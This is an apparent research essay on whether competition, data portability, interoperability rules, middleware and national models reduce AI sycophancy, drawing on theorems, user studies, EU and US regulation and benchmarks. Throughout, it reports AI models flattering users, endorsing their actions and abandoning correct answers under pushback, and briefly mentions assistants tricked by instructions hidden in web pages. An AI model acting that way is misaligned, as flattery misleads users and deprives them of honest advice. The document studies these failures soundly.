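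for every action and every situation, where c is a constant. In other words, some weighted average of the companies' objectives must come within ε of the user's own objective, apart from a constant. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the companies' objectives, so the user's objective must lie in or near this hull. No single company's objective has to be close to it.

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults assistants made by drug companies. Suppose drug A would benefit a patient by 0.6 and drug B by 0.5, and each company gains an extra 0.2 when the doctor prescribes its own drug. Company A values the two prescriptions at 0.8 and 0.5, and company B values them at 0.6 and 0.7. The averages are 0.7 and 0.6, each 0.1 above the patient's benefit, so the two biases cancel and ε is zero.

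The proof starts from a market in equilibrium, where no company can gain by changing its assistant alone. Either drug company could switch to a perfectly honest assistant, and the doctor would then act on its advice. Since neither would gain by switching, each must be doing at least as well now as it would if the doctor had honest advice. The average of their objectives must therefore also be at least as high. That average equals the doctor's own objective plus a constant, so the doctor must already be doing as well as with honest advice.

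When ε is above zero, the user's result is within 2ε of what they would get with an aligned model. This version of the theorem also requires that an aligned model could provide enough information for the user to identify the best action.

To test how easily a real set of models might meet the condition, Collina and colleagues prompted a language model to play a person judging 1,000 ethical scenarios. They then created the rival "AIs" by giving the model the same task with up to 100 rewordings of the prompt. The best weighted average of the rivals matched the person's judgements much better than any single rival. They found the same with film ratings and opinion surveys. But rewording a prompt mostly adds scattered differences, which are the easiest kind to cancel by averaging.

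### A reward for agreement that every company shares

Flattery is harder to cancel out because the companies are all biased in the same direction. Suppose a user will resign unless an assistant gives a good reason to stay. There is a 40% chance that such a reason exists, and if it does, staying would benefit the user by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Every company values the user's benefit, but also gains 0.3 when the user does what they already wanted, perhaps because satisfied users keep their subscriptions.

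However these companies are weighted to match the user's objective, their average contains the full 0.3. The best constant only halves this error, leaving ε at 0.15, so the theorem guarantees only that the user will come within 0.3 of an aligned model's result. In this example, when there is a reason to stay, a company that mentions it gains 0.2 from the user's better outcome but loses 0.3 from the disagreement. No company mentions it, however many there are, and the user falls short of the aligned model's result by 0.08 on average.

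If staying were better by 0.5, every company would gain by speaking up. At least among companies that care about their users' outcomes, a shared reward for agreement therefore does damage when the harm to the user is smaller than the reward. A company that cared only about agreement would stay silent in both cases.

A single company with the opposite incentive would fix the problem. If it gained 0.3 when users did *not* follow their leaning, giving it half the total weight would exactly cancel the other companies' reward. It would also have an incentive to mention the case for staying. Krishna and Morgan's theorem about experts similarly requires an adviser with the opposite bias.

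Few if any businesses seem to profit from contradicting their customers in general, but some have a stake in one side of a question. An assistant offered by the user's employer might gain 0.5 if the user stays, which outweighs the 0.3 for agreement, so it would tell a user who wanted to leave the reason to stay. It would be useless to a colleague who wanted to stay and ought to leave, who would need an assistant from, say, a recruiter. Fixed leans on both sides of a question can therefore protect users from shared flattery, provided that each lean is larger than the reward for agreement.

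Users also have to choose well. In another version of the theorem, the user evaluates every assistant and then uses only the one that leads to the best results. A company that switched to honest advice would win this user, and that threat pressures the other companies to give good advice. If the user instead picks the assistant they most enjoy, they would ignore even a perfectly aligned one that a company could offer.

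The model also makes the unusual assumption that companies gain or lose from what the user does, even if the user chose another company's assistant. A company that depends on subscriptions cares more about being chosen, so its assistant has to offer whatever users base their choice on. This makes competition work even better than in the theorem if users choose by results, but it pushes assistants toward flattery if they choose by enjoyment.

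### Does personalization help?

Companies serve many users, and a single model may have to balance one user's interests against another's. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) extend the theorem to many users and find that competition works better when companies can treat users differently.

Suppose two users, Ann and Ben, need the same fact. One company gains 1 if Ann acts on it and 2 if Ben does nothing. The other company has the same payoffs with Ann and Ben swapped. If each company must offer everyone the same model, telling one user means telling both. A company would then gain 1 but lose 2 by sharing the fact, so both stay silent. If they can personalize their models, the first company tells Ann, the second tells Ben, and both users get what they need.

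The general result rests on several assumptions:

- Each company's objective splits into separate parts, one for each user, so the company has no stake in how users' decisions combine.
- Each user's benefit is close to a weighted sum of the companies' parts for that user, with no negative weights.
- Users choose the assistant that serves them best and make the best use of what it tells them.
- The aligned model that serves as the benchmark has only the information that the companies meeting these conditions have in common.

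Personalization also preserves the guarantee for existing users when someone with very different interests joins the market. If everyone gets the same model, one such newcomer can break that guarantee.

None of this removes a reward for agreement that all the companies share. Each company's part for Ann would include a bonus for agreeing with what she already wants to do, and its part for Ben would include the same kind of bonus. A weighted sum can cancel those bonuses only if it includes a negative weight. Personalization resolves conflicts between users, so it doesn't address flattery, which occurs within each user's own conversations. Personalization may even make the bonus easier to earn, since a stored profile can contain the opinion the user wants confirmed.

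Collina and colleagues tested their conditions on survey data, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the companies. Weighted combinations of the models came close to the groups' opinions, and adding models brought them closer. But they defined a group's benefit from an answer as the share of its members who would choose that answer, so a model that tells people what they already think serves them perfectly. The test is good evidence that models' opinions differ enough to cover those of many groups, but it can't distinguish good advice from flattery.

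### What users reward

Whether users choose by results or by enjoyment is a question for experiments, and the two largest studies seem to disagree.

Cheng and colleagues measured how often eleven AI models endorsed something a person had done or planned to do. On 3,027 general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the action in 39% of the replies that took a clear side. The models did so in about 87% of cases, more than twice as often. The "49% more often" in the paper's summary is therefore a gap in percentage points, rather than a relative rise from 39% to 58%. The chart in the journal version labels each model with its difference from the human 39%, and The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* gives those differences as 38 to 55 percentage points.

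Some models were more flattering than others. On 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, Gemini sided with the poster 18% of the time and Qwen 79%. Someone who wanted candour about a quarrel could have got much more of it by switching from Qwen to Gemini.

In three experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated flattering replies from AI assistants 9% to 15% higher in quality, reported 6% to 9% more trust in the source, and were 13% more willing to return to it. Participants often described the flattering assistants as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the most realistic experiment, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their past with an assistant that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. The flattering assistant endorsed users about as often as leading commercial products do. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market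 forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem of flattery.

Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, has described the same pressure. The Decoder reports that he said sycophancy was a deliberate result of RLHF, after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities.

Conlon and Schwardmann are more optimistic about the market. Across their 54 additional models, they found no clear upward trend in flattery by release date since 2024. The estimated slope was slightly positive but could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.136). Even if the trend were real, models would take about ten years to become as flattering as the chatbot they had instructed to make people feel confident in their leaning.

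The instruction raised the share of considerations on the user's side from 62% to 77%, but participants did not prefer that chatbot either. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary version, and they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again. These differences are tiny, and the last is only marginally significant. Using a better model had a larger effect, as people rated GPT-5.2 0.18 points more useful than the older GPT-4o and were about 5 percentage points more likely to want it again.

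The ordinary chatbot brought opposing groups 0.22 standard deviations closer together, with each group moving roughly 0.11 away from its initial leaning. People who used AI at least weekly moved more than those who used it less, which is some evidence against the fear that heavy users are the easiest to flatter.

### Can both studies be right?

The studies asked different questions, and their results are easier to reconcile side by side.

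| | Cheng and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|
| What people considered | Personal conflicts | 30 decisions, mostly economic |
| Assistants compared for preference | Endorsing and disapproving | Ordinary and more flattering |
| Which one people preferred | Endorsing | Ordinary, by a small margin |
| Comparison with people who had no AI | No | Yes |

Both preferences would make sense if people like a certain amount of agreement and dislike too little or too much. Suppose users most enjoy agreement at level 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. They would prefer an ordinary assistant at 6 to both a disapproving one at 1 and a flatterer at 8. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest something similar, writing that existing models may already be close to users' "bliss point".

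OpenAI may have gone too far in trying to please users with a GPT-4o update that it later withdrew. The Decoder quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the model "too sycophant-y and annoying".

If this explanation is right, the flat trend is less reassuring than it looks. Competition would push every company to 6 and keep it there, even if sound advice required a 3. A company could gain customers by reducing flattery only if users wanted less than they get now, and neither study tested that directly. Conlon and Schwardmann tested only an increase in flattery. Cheng and colleagues tested disapproval, a much bigger change than a friendly assistant that asks about the other person's side. They considered including a neutral assistant, but found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

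The different comparisons also matter for the effects on users. In the experiment with real conflicts, people with the flattering assistant rated themselves about 1 point more "in the right", on a seven-point scale, than people with the disapproving one. If people would have chosen 4 without AI, flattery could have raised their ratings to 5 while disapproval had no effect, or disapproval could have lowered them to 3 while flattery had no effect. Only a group without AI could show which happened. Conlon and Schwardmann had such a group, so they could show that an ordinary flattering chatbot was better than none for the decisions in their study, but nobody can yet say whether this is true for conflicts.

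The subjects people discussed probably also explain part of the difference. Most of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks paid participants according to their decisions, which gave them a reason to want accuracy. They asked for AI help more often on tasks that had a correct answer, and less often on moral ones. They resemble the readers Gentzkow and Shapiro describe, who want the truth and will leave a source that turns out to be wrong. A person describing a quarrel may want to feel justified, and no later result will prove the assistant wrong. Morality alone can't explain the difference, though, because the chatbot moderated moral choices about as much as others. How much of $3 to give a stranger may matter less to a person's self-image than whether they treated their sister badly.

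Even people who want accuracy may reward flattery if they can't recognize it. A participant who calls a flattering assistant "objective" is choosing the source that seems more accurate. If the participant had asked about a dispute with a sister, a competitor could win them over by showing that the assistant would have told the sister she was right too, but the competitor would first have to know about the conversation. Competitors could instead cite published tests that reverse the user's side of a dispute.

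Participants in both studies reported their intentions after one conversation or several short ones. Neither study observed people choosing between real products over months. Leaving an assistant that already holds a person's history takes more effort than reporting an intention.

Competition is most likely to reward candour when the buyer is not the person being flattered. Collina and colleagues mention an employer that evaluates several assistants and then signs a contract with one. A hospital could choose an assistant for its doctors by checking how their patients fared, and the people choosing would not be the ones flattered when the assistant confirmed a doctor's first diagnosis. The doctors might still complain that it was less agreeable than the assistant they used at home.

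## Would easier switching and interoperability help?

Competition disciplines a company only if its customers can leave. Someone who has used one assistant for two years may have hundreds of conversations stored in it, and holding down a button on their phone probably opens the assistant that the phone's software favours. Some proposals would make it easier to leave, and others would make companies' products work together so that users don't have to rely on only one.

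Easier switching strengthens whatever incentive users already give AI companies, whether to flatter or to be candid. Suppose a candid assistant would lose 60 users a month because it contradicted them, while a flattering one would lose 10 who noticed the flattery and disliked it. Flattery then keeps 50 more users. If new rules doubled the number who leave, the losses would be 120 and 20, and flattery's advantage would double to 100. If the original numbers were reversed, the same rules would double the advantage of candour. Experiments disagree about what users prefer. People also often miss it when an adviser agrees with them too readily, which is harder to notice than a price rise.

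### Taking a history to a new assistant

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all let users download their past conversations, and Anthropic and Google offer tools for importing memories from another assistant. Anthropic's tool gives users a prompt to paste into their old assistant, which then lists its stored memories of them. They then paste that list into Claude.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people get a machine-readable copy of the personal data they have provided to a company and pass it to another. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law for the largest platforms, goes further for services the European Commission has designated. According to the Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), users can now authorise other companies to fetch data such as their search history, and more than 40 companies have built on this access.

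None of the 23 services designated at the time of the review was a standalone chatbot. A white paper from ICLE, a law and economics research centre, argues that the Commission can't designate an AI company under the DMA unless its product fits an existing category, such as search engine, browser or virtual assistant. The Commission concluded in its review that the law needed no amendment, but it will assess whether some AI services count as virtual assistants.

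The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under a different law, the Digital Services Act. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists the resulting duties, which include risk assessments, independent audits and data access. These might do more to reduce flattery than portability would, because an auditor can ask ChatGPT the same question from both sides, while a user normally sees only one answer. But the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, and someone asking whether to resign may never trigger a search.

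The Utah Legislature's *Utah Digital Choice Act* (2025), in force since July 2026, requires social media companies to hand over a user's data in a portable format and to exchange data with rival services through an open protocol. It covers services that mainly display their account holders' posts, which leaves out ordinary chatbots. The legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have put companion chatbots under the state's privacy act, which lets consumers request a copy of their data. The bill passed the House 68 to 1 but did not pass the Senate, according to the legal database Ungovr. The law firm Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes chatbot laws in several other states, which mostly concern disclosure and safety, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine.

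One advantage of starting again with a new assistant is that it has no information yet about what the user wants to hear. Importing a profile removes this advantage, and profiles tend to make models more agreeable.

The format of the import probably matters a good deal, since Bensal and colleagues found more sycophancy with extracted notes than with whole conversations. A tool that prompts the old assistant for its memories transfers something close to those notes. Utah's act doesn't require companies to hand over their own inferences about a user, and European regulators interpret the GDPR similarly. A legal right to portability therefore mainly covers the conversations themselves. These may be safer to move, but the new provider will probably extract its own notes from them.

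A shared profile also weakens a second opinion. In the earlier example, five models with a flattery of 1 had a mean squared error of 1.2. If the same imported profile raised each model's flattery to 1.5, the error would be 0.2 + 2.25 = 2.45. Users could avoid much of this by importing their circumstances without their opinions. From July 2027, the Utah Legislature's *Data Sharing Amendments* (2026) will let social media users transfer only the data they select. But few people will know which line of their profile prompts an assistant to agree with them, so an import tool would have to separate facts from opinions by default.

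Portability also creates a privacy risk. A person's conversations with an assistant may describe a partner's illness or a colleague's drinking, and an export copies all of it to another company. Utah's amended law requires other users' consent before their data is transferred with someone else's social connections. That works on a social network, where the company can ask those users through their accounts, but a partner who is only mentioned in someone's conversations has no account through which a company could ask.

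### Choice screens and default settings

A choice screen is a menu of rival products that a device or service shows when someone first uses it. The DMA requires such menus for some browsers and search engines, and the Commission reports in its review that use of alternative browsers surged as a result. The Commission hasn't designated any virtual assistant, so it can't yet require a menu of AI assistants in the same way, but it has pressed the large platforms to make default settings easier to change for AI services.

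A menu of assistants might spread users across more companies, but people would choose mostly by name, before asking any of the assistants a question. Their choices would give companies no reason to flatter less. That could change if the menu listed each assistant's result on a published reversal test, which would give users information that their own conversations don't. The testers would have to keep changing the questions, or companies would train their models to pass the test.

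### Access to phones and messaging apps

*Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, supports forcing Google to open its Android phone software to rival assistants. Bruegel points out that most people carry one phone, so an assistant that can't work properly on it can't really reach them.

On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to give rival AI assistants access to Android features. According to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), users will be able to call up their preferred assistant by voice, as they now can with "Hey Google", and have it do things in other apps, such as book a taxi. About 60% of EU users have an Android device. A second order requires Google to share anonymised search data with rival search engines, including chatbots that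 offer search, from January 2027.

The Android order covers twelve features, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis. Google has until August 2027 to make most of the changes, and until August 2028 to allow constant listening for a rival's wake word. For five features, including reading data stored by other apps and controlling the screen, Google may require the rival to be certified first.

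Google objects on security and privacy grounds. Siddiqui (2026), in *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*, reports that Google warned of a security catastrophe if outside apps get deep permissions on the phone. The worry has some substance, because an assistant that can read messages and operate other apps could do a lot of damage if an attacker tricked it with instructions hidden in a web page. Google appealed to the EU's court in September. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* quotes Google's competition director as saying that people use Search for "their most personal questions" and that the required anonymisation is inadequate.

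The Commission replies that the orders contain safeguards. It developed an anonymisation method with privacy experts, and Google may assess whether sending search data to a particular company poses serious risks. On Android, Google may require a rival to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks" before certifying it, and may suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence that the assistant is harming users.

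These safeguards also limit competition. The Wolters Kluwer analysis argues that the five restricted features are almost exactly the ones most valuable to a rival, and that conditions this vague are hard for a regulator to check. It also finds the conditions hard to reconcile with an earlier decision about Apple, in which the Commission refused to let a platform's owner decide who may connect. An independent certifier would answer that objection better, and the order allows for one, subject to Google's approval.

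The dispute over WhatsApp falls under ordinary competition law. Meta changed its terms in a way that kept rival companies' chatbots off the app, leaving only its own assistant there, and later offered to let rivals back for a fee. On 9 June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to restore their earlier access while an investigation continues (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The order lasts until June 2029 or the end of the case. Meta said it would appeal, and complained that some of the world's largest companies would get free use of a service that many European businesses pay for. The Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, said that rivals could not have sustained the fee. The Commission also rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them (MLex, *Meta’s interim order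 over AI assistants published by EU Commission*).

These cases may well give Europeans a real choice of assistant in places where they now have only one. They regulate access to users but not what the assistants say. Someone in a quarrel who could ask three assistants from within WhatsApp would still give all three the same one-sided account. Access does make it easier to get a second opinion on the spot, which helps with fixed leanings, and it would help with flattery if one of the available assistants were noticeably more candid. The search data could even make rivals more alike, since they would all learn from the same people's searches and clicks.

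### Shared protocols

In 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common set of rules for exchanging information between assistants and files, calendars and other services. OpenAI and Google have since adopted it. A developer can build a calendar connection once and offer it to several assistants, which gives people one less reason to stay with the assistant they already use.

Companies have done this voluntarily. The final Android order moved away from prescribing technical interfaces for some features and instead lets Google choose how to achieve the required results. The Wolters Kluwer analysis describes this as a loss, because outsiders can test a published interface more easily than a promised result.

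The effect of interoperability on flattery depends on what information the assistants share. If several assistants use one store of memories, they all have access to the same user opinions, and the user gets the weaker second opinion described above without importing anything. A protocol could instead label each item as a circumstance, a preference or an opinion, so that an assistant giving advice could request only the circumstances.

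### A layer between the user and the models

In 2020, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford proposed "middleware" for social media, independent services that would choose and rank a platform's content for users. Something similar is possible for AI advice, and services such as OpenRouter and Poe already give users many companies' models through one account. These services depend on the access that model providers choose to sell, and no general law requires providers to supply independent services on fair terms.

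Sending the same question to several models doesn't remove the flattery they share, and choosing among the answers can add to it. Suppose each of five models agrees with a mistaken user 60% of the time, independently of the others. Software that queries all five and shows the answer the user will like best would have an agreeing answer to choose 99% of the time. If it looked for a well-argued objection instead, it would have a disagreeing answer to start from 92% of the time. Real models' answers are correlated, so both figures would be lower, but how the software ranks answers would still matter more than how many models it consults. If it learned its ranking from users' votes, it would probably drift toward agreeable answers, since voters in Chatbot Arena favour them.

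A layer could do more by removing the user's view before any adviser sees the question. "I've had enough and I'm resigning tomorrow, is that right?" would become "A person has no savings and no other offer. Should they resign now or later?" Some evidence supports this. Several models in the experiments by Huang and Zhang and by Jain and colleagues shifted less when they could not see or infer the user's view.

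Those experiments withheld information that the researchers had identified in advance. Removing the user's view from a real account is harder, because the rewritten version may keep their one-sided choice of details. The model doing the rewriting also reads the original, so the user's view can sway it too. A developer could check for this by writing pairs of messages with the same facts and opposite leanings, then asking readers to guess the leaning from the rewritten versions. If the rewriting had removed the view, readers would guess right about half the time, so 80% accuracy would mean that much of it remained.

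The layer can also ask the question from both sides. Averaging one model's answers to the two versions cancels its flattery, but giving each version to a different model works less well. If one model's flattery is 2 and the other's is 1, the average is off by half the difference, or 0.5, in favor of the side given to the more flattering model. That is still much better than the error of 1.5 from asking both models only from the user's side, but a layer that can make four requests should put both versions to both models.

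Asking from both sides would also balance the arguments a user sees, as well as the verdict. Conlon and Schwardmann found that their ordinary chatbot gave points supporting the user's leaning at a rate of 40% and points against it at a rate of 26%. At those rates, two independent requests from the user's own side would produce 64% of the supporting points and 45% of the opposing ones, while one request from each side would produce 56% of each. This calculation assumes the rates stay fixed, and the study did not test asking from both sides.

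Removing the user's view can also remove relevant facts, such as how unhappy they are at work. The layer could keep "has slept badly for three months" and delete "so I'm obviously right to go", but fact and opinion won't always be this easy to separate.

Consulting several companies also means telling each of them about the user's marriage or health. The rewriting step partly addresses this problem because it can remove names and workplaces along with opinions, particularly if it runs on the user's own phone. The Android order should make running it there easier in Europe, because it requires Google to let other companies use the phone's built-in AI models and install their own. Neither feature is among the five that need certification. A layer that only gave advice would have little need to read other apps or control the screen, so it could avoid most of the security dispute.

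The operator of such a layer must still find customers, and people who enjoy being agreed with won't look for a service that reduces agreement. The best time to offer it may be when someone sets up a phone or an account, before they are in a dispute and want support for their side. An employer or a health service could also turn it on for its employees or patients and give them a visible way to turn it off.

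## Do national and culturally specific models give different counsel?

Models from rival American companies may share many of the same leanings, so a model built in another country, for other languages and under other laws, seems like a useful second adviser. Governments from Portugal to South Korea are backing such models, partly to be independent of foreign suppliers, which is the motive Gordon (2026) emphasises in *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice*. But a model described as national can be made mostly of parts from other countries.

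### Which parts are local?

A developer can make a model local at any of five layers:

- Pretraining text supplies its languages, its knowledge and many of its assumptions about how people live.
- The base model can be the developer's own, trained from scratch, or somebody else's with further pretraining on local text.
- Raters, and whoever writes the example dialogues, teach the model what a good answer looks like.
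- Written rules set out how it should handle contested subjects.
- Filters required by law block or replace some answers, either through training or through software around the model.

Training text, rules and filters mostly shift every user's answers in the same direction, so they affect the fixed lean, d. User-dependent agreement, λ, depends more on the example dialogues and ratings. A country could therefore supply its own text and rules and still get a model that flatters its users, if the dialogues and ratings come from abroad.

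SEA-LION, a family of open models for Southeast Asia, relies heavily on other developers' work. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes two models built on bases from the American company NVIDIA. AI Singapore pretrained them further on up to 150 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with extra weight on Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tamil and Vietnamese. For the smaller model, this took less than five days on 32 chips. After all its training, the larger model's score on a regional benchmark rose from 49.3 to 63.4. But AI Singapore kept NVIDIA's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, and it cuts Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many pieces as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer did. In the last stage of training, a stronger model scores SEA-LION's answers, and SEA-LION learns to choose what the stronger model would have chosen. This is one way that models from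 different countries come to resemble each other.

The base can also change between versions. *OpenSeal* (2026) reports that earlier SEA-LION models used bases from Meta and Google, and that some used Alibaba's Qwen, as did SeaLLM 3, a rival regional model.

The German consortium OpenGPT-X did more of the work on its model, Teuken, locally. It trained the base model itself on text in all 24 official EU languages, though much of that text is English. Portugal launched Amália, an open model for European Portuguese, in July 2026 (Jungco, 2026, *Portugal Launches ‘Amália,’ an Open-Source AI Model Built for European Portuguese*). A few projects, such as Switzerland's Apertus, are publicly funded at every stage.

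The Indian company Sarvam built Sarvam-M by further training a base model from France's Mistral on Indian languages. India's government launched the Chariot-1 models in November 2026 and calls them indigenous, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Not every sovereign project is meant to advise the public. South Korea plans to train its existing sovereign model on cybersecurity data, according to Telecompaper's *South Korea plans sovereign cybersecurity AI model by year-end*.

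China's DeepSeek trains its own base models and works under Chinese law. The government requires Chinese models to embed socialist values, and *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) lists further laws that require content filtering and prohibit anything that "endangers national security". DeepSeek mainly borrows training text, much of it in English.

### Do models hold their home country's opinions?

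Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in each of the UN's six official languages. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked how favourably its writer seemed to view the person. The ratings varied with the model's region and the language of the question. American models asked in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably, while Chinese models asked in Chinese favoured Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models made for Arabic speakers were at the conservative and nationalist end of the range. Teuken, which its developers designed to reflect European values, was an outlier at the progressive end when asked in French or Spanish.

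However, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, found that all 20 models they tested, ten Chinese and ten American, answered questions about ordinary moral values more like Americans than like Chinese people. They gave the models two questionnaires that thousands of people in both countries had already answered. One asked about loyalty, purity and similar moral concerns, and the other asked whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia are justifiable. On the second questionnaire, the models' average similarity to Americans was 0.30 higher than to Chinese people (on a scale where 1 is identical), and this gap was only 0.03 smaller in the Chinese models. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, reduced the gap only slightly.

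The first questionnaire's results need some care to interpret, because even the average Chinese answer was slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. But each model's answers leaned further toward the Americans' than that average did.

*DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) also found that DeepSeek's models were closer to American survey answers than to Chinese ones. Only GPT-4.1, an American model, came close to the Chinese answers, when asked in Chinese. By contrast, *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) concludes that American and Chinese models reflect their home country's values and that the language of the question makes no significant difference. It inferred values from responses to debate statements, using machine-assigned labels, so the difference in method may explain the disagreement.

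The largest test of political positions found that a model's country of origin did not predict its position (p = 0.872). Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave a Swiss election questionnaire to 66 models from five countries and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. All the models were in one narrow region left of centre. Agreement among the leading models from 19 families was 92.3%, compared with 88.6% among members of the same Swiss party.

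Differences in study design may explain why these results don't match Buyl's. Buyl and colleagues compared models with one another and subtracted the average score for each kind of figure, which also removes any opinion that the models share. Their sample also included Russian and Arabic models, which Barmettler's lacked. The subjects matter too, since Chinese law has little bearing on a Swiss minimum wage.

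Models from different countries differ most clearly on subjects that a government cares about. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked 145 political questions and found that Chinese models refused more often, wrote less and made more errors than other models. These differences were smaller on less sensitive questions. They were larger than the differences between asking in Chinese and in English, though the study can't show that regulation caused them. But when *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 50 factual claims critical of China, ten of the models treated the claims much like any other political topic.

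On foreign policy, a model's votes don't necessarily match those of the country where it was developed. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet, Gemini and DeepSeek vote on 5,555 United Nations resolutions. Among the Security Council's five permanent members, DeepSeek voted most like France, and all four models voted least like the United States. Many of the resolutions state broad humanitarian principles that the United States rejected as part of a larger package, so the models may have been voting for the principles.

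Advice about a job or an ailing parent is probably closer to the values questionnaires than to a question about Tiananmen Square. *CCD-Bench* (2025) gave 17 popular models dilemmas in which each option reflected a different region's culture, and they favoured the Nordic option. Adding another popular model to a panel may therefore repeat the same lean.

Asking in a different language can sometimes change a model's advice more than switching models does. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that models match only a few countries' opinions well, but that asking in a country's language can steer them toward its views. The effect varies by model. When Barmettler asked models in four national languages how to vote in 48 Swiss referenda, GPT-5.4 gave the same vote in all four languages 98% of the time, while Mistral's model did so only 50% of the time.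 Such differences could come from weak language skills as easily as from culture, since one of the languages was Romansh, which has about 60,000 regular speakers.

### Do some countries' models flatter less?

All of these studies measure d. The best data on λ for Chinese models come from Liu, Li and colleagues (2026). *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* tested three models on 12,165 yes-or-no questions from Chinese web searches. Each model got every question twice, once with a user who believed the answer was yes and once with a user who believed it was no. The models could also answer "uncertain".

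λ can be estimated from their figures. If a correct answer scores 100, an uncertain one 50 and a wrong one 0, the estimate is half the gap between a model's average score when the user is right and its average score when the user is wrong.

| Model | λ, answering at once | λ, reasoning first | λ, reasoning first and told not to accommodate the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 2.7 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
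| DeepSeek-V3.2 | about 0 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5.6 |

Three models from the same country, answering in the same language, evidently differ a lot. The instruction nearly removed the flattery in Qwen but not in Doubao. All three models had a higher λ when they reasoned first.

DeepSeek's results show why it matters to test with users who are right as well as users who are wrong. When it answered at once and the user was wrong, DeepSeek changed 12.1% of its correct answers to wrong ones, the highest rate in that setting. Its accuracy also fell when the user was right, from 51.5% to 48.1%, so any stated opinion seems to have disrupted its answers without moving them toward the user's view. A test with only mistaken users would have missed this and ranked DeepSeek as the most sycophantic of the three.

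Liu and colleagues didn't test American models. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) compared ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 1,000 personal conflicts, each told once from each side. DeepSeek told both parties that they were not at fault in 82.3% of cases through its programming interface, but in 43% through its consumer app. In most other comparisons the apps were more flattering, for example by validating the user or softening criticism.

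Whatever a company adds to its app can roughly halve a model's tendency to side with both parties, but it can also make other kinds of flattery worse. A national project that builds on a foreign company's open model gets the model without those additions, so it would need to run its own tests for flattery.

How often smaller models back down doesn't follow nationality either. In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, Pokharel and Agrawal (2026) objected to models' answers in six languages without suggesting another answer. On questions about common misconceptions, China's Qwen abandoned 64% of its correct answers in English but 22% in Chinese and 10% in Japanese. Of the American models, Llama abandoned about half in every language, and GPT-5.4 mini between 16% and 26%. So Qwen backed down more often than Llama in English, but less often than GPT-5.4 mini in Japanese.

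Other studies find that models agree with opinions more often in some languages, but they don't always separate deference from a difference in the views the models express. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad, 2026) tested three older American models on 353 opinions about subjects such as abortion and atheism. GPT-4o mini agreed with 45% of them in Arabic and 18% in English, and Claude 3.5 Haiku with 21% and 3%. But the prompts attributed each opinion to a friend of the user, and the study didn't also test the opposite opinion. A model that expresses different views in Arabic could produce the same result without deferring to anyone.

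Politeness also complicates comparisons between languages. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that four of seven models explicitly refuted users' errors less often in Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba than in English. When models did push back in those languages, they mostly did so indirectly. Readers used to indirect correction may understand it, so native speakers would have to judge whether the correction was clear.

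*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) offers the strongest argument that a local model could reduce flattery. The study tested six small open models in 38 languages and compared the probabilities each model gave to two prewritten answers, one that endorsed the user's opinion and one that didn't.

| Model | Widely used languages | Languages with less training text | Languages nearly absent from training |
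|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (US) | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Gemma 3 (US) | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 (China) | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Mistral 7B (France) | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Sarvam-M (India) | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

In widely used languages, the American, Chinese and French models in the table scored within four points of one another. Sarvam-M did best in the middle group, which includes Hindi, Tamil and Urdu, but did very badly in languages its developers hadn't targeted, such as Khmer and Lao.

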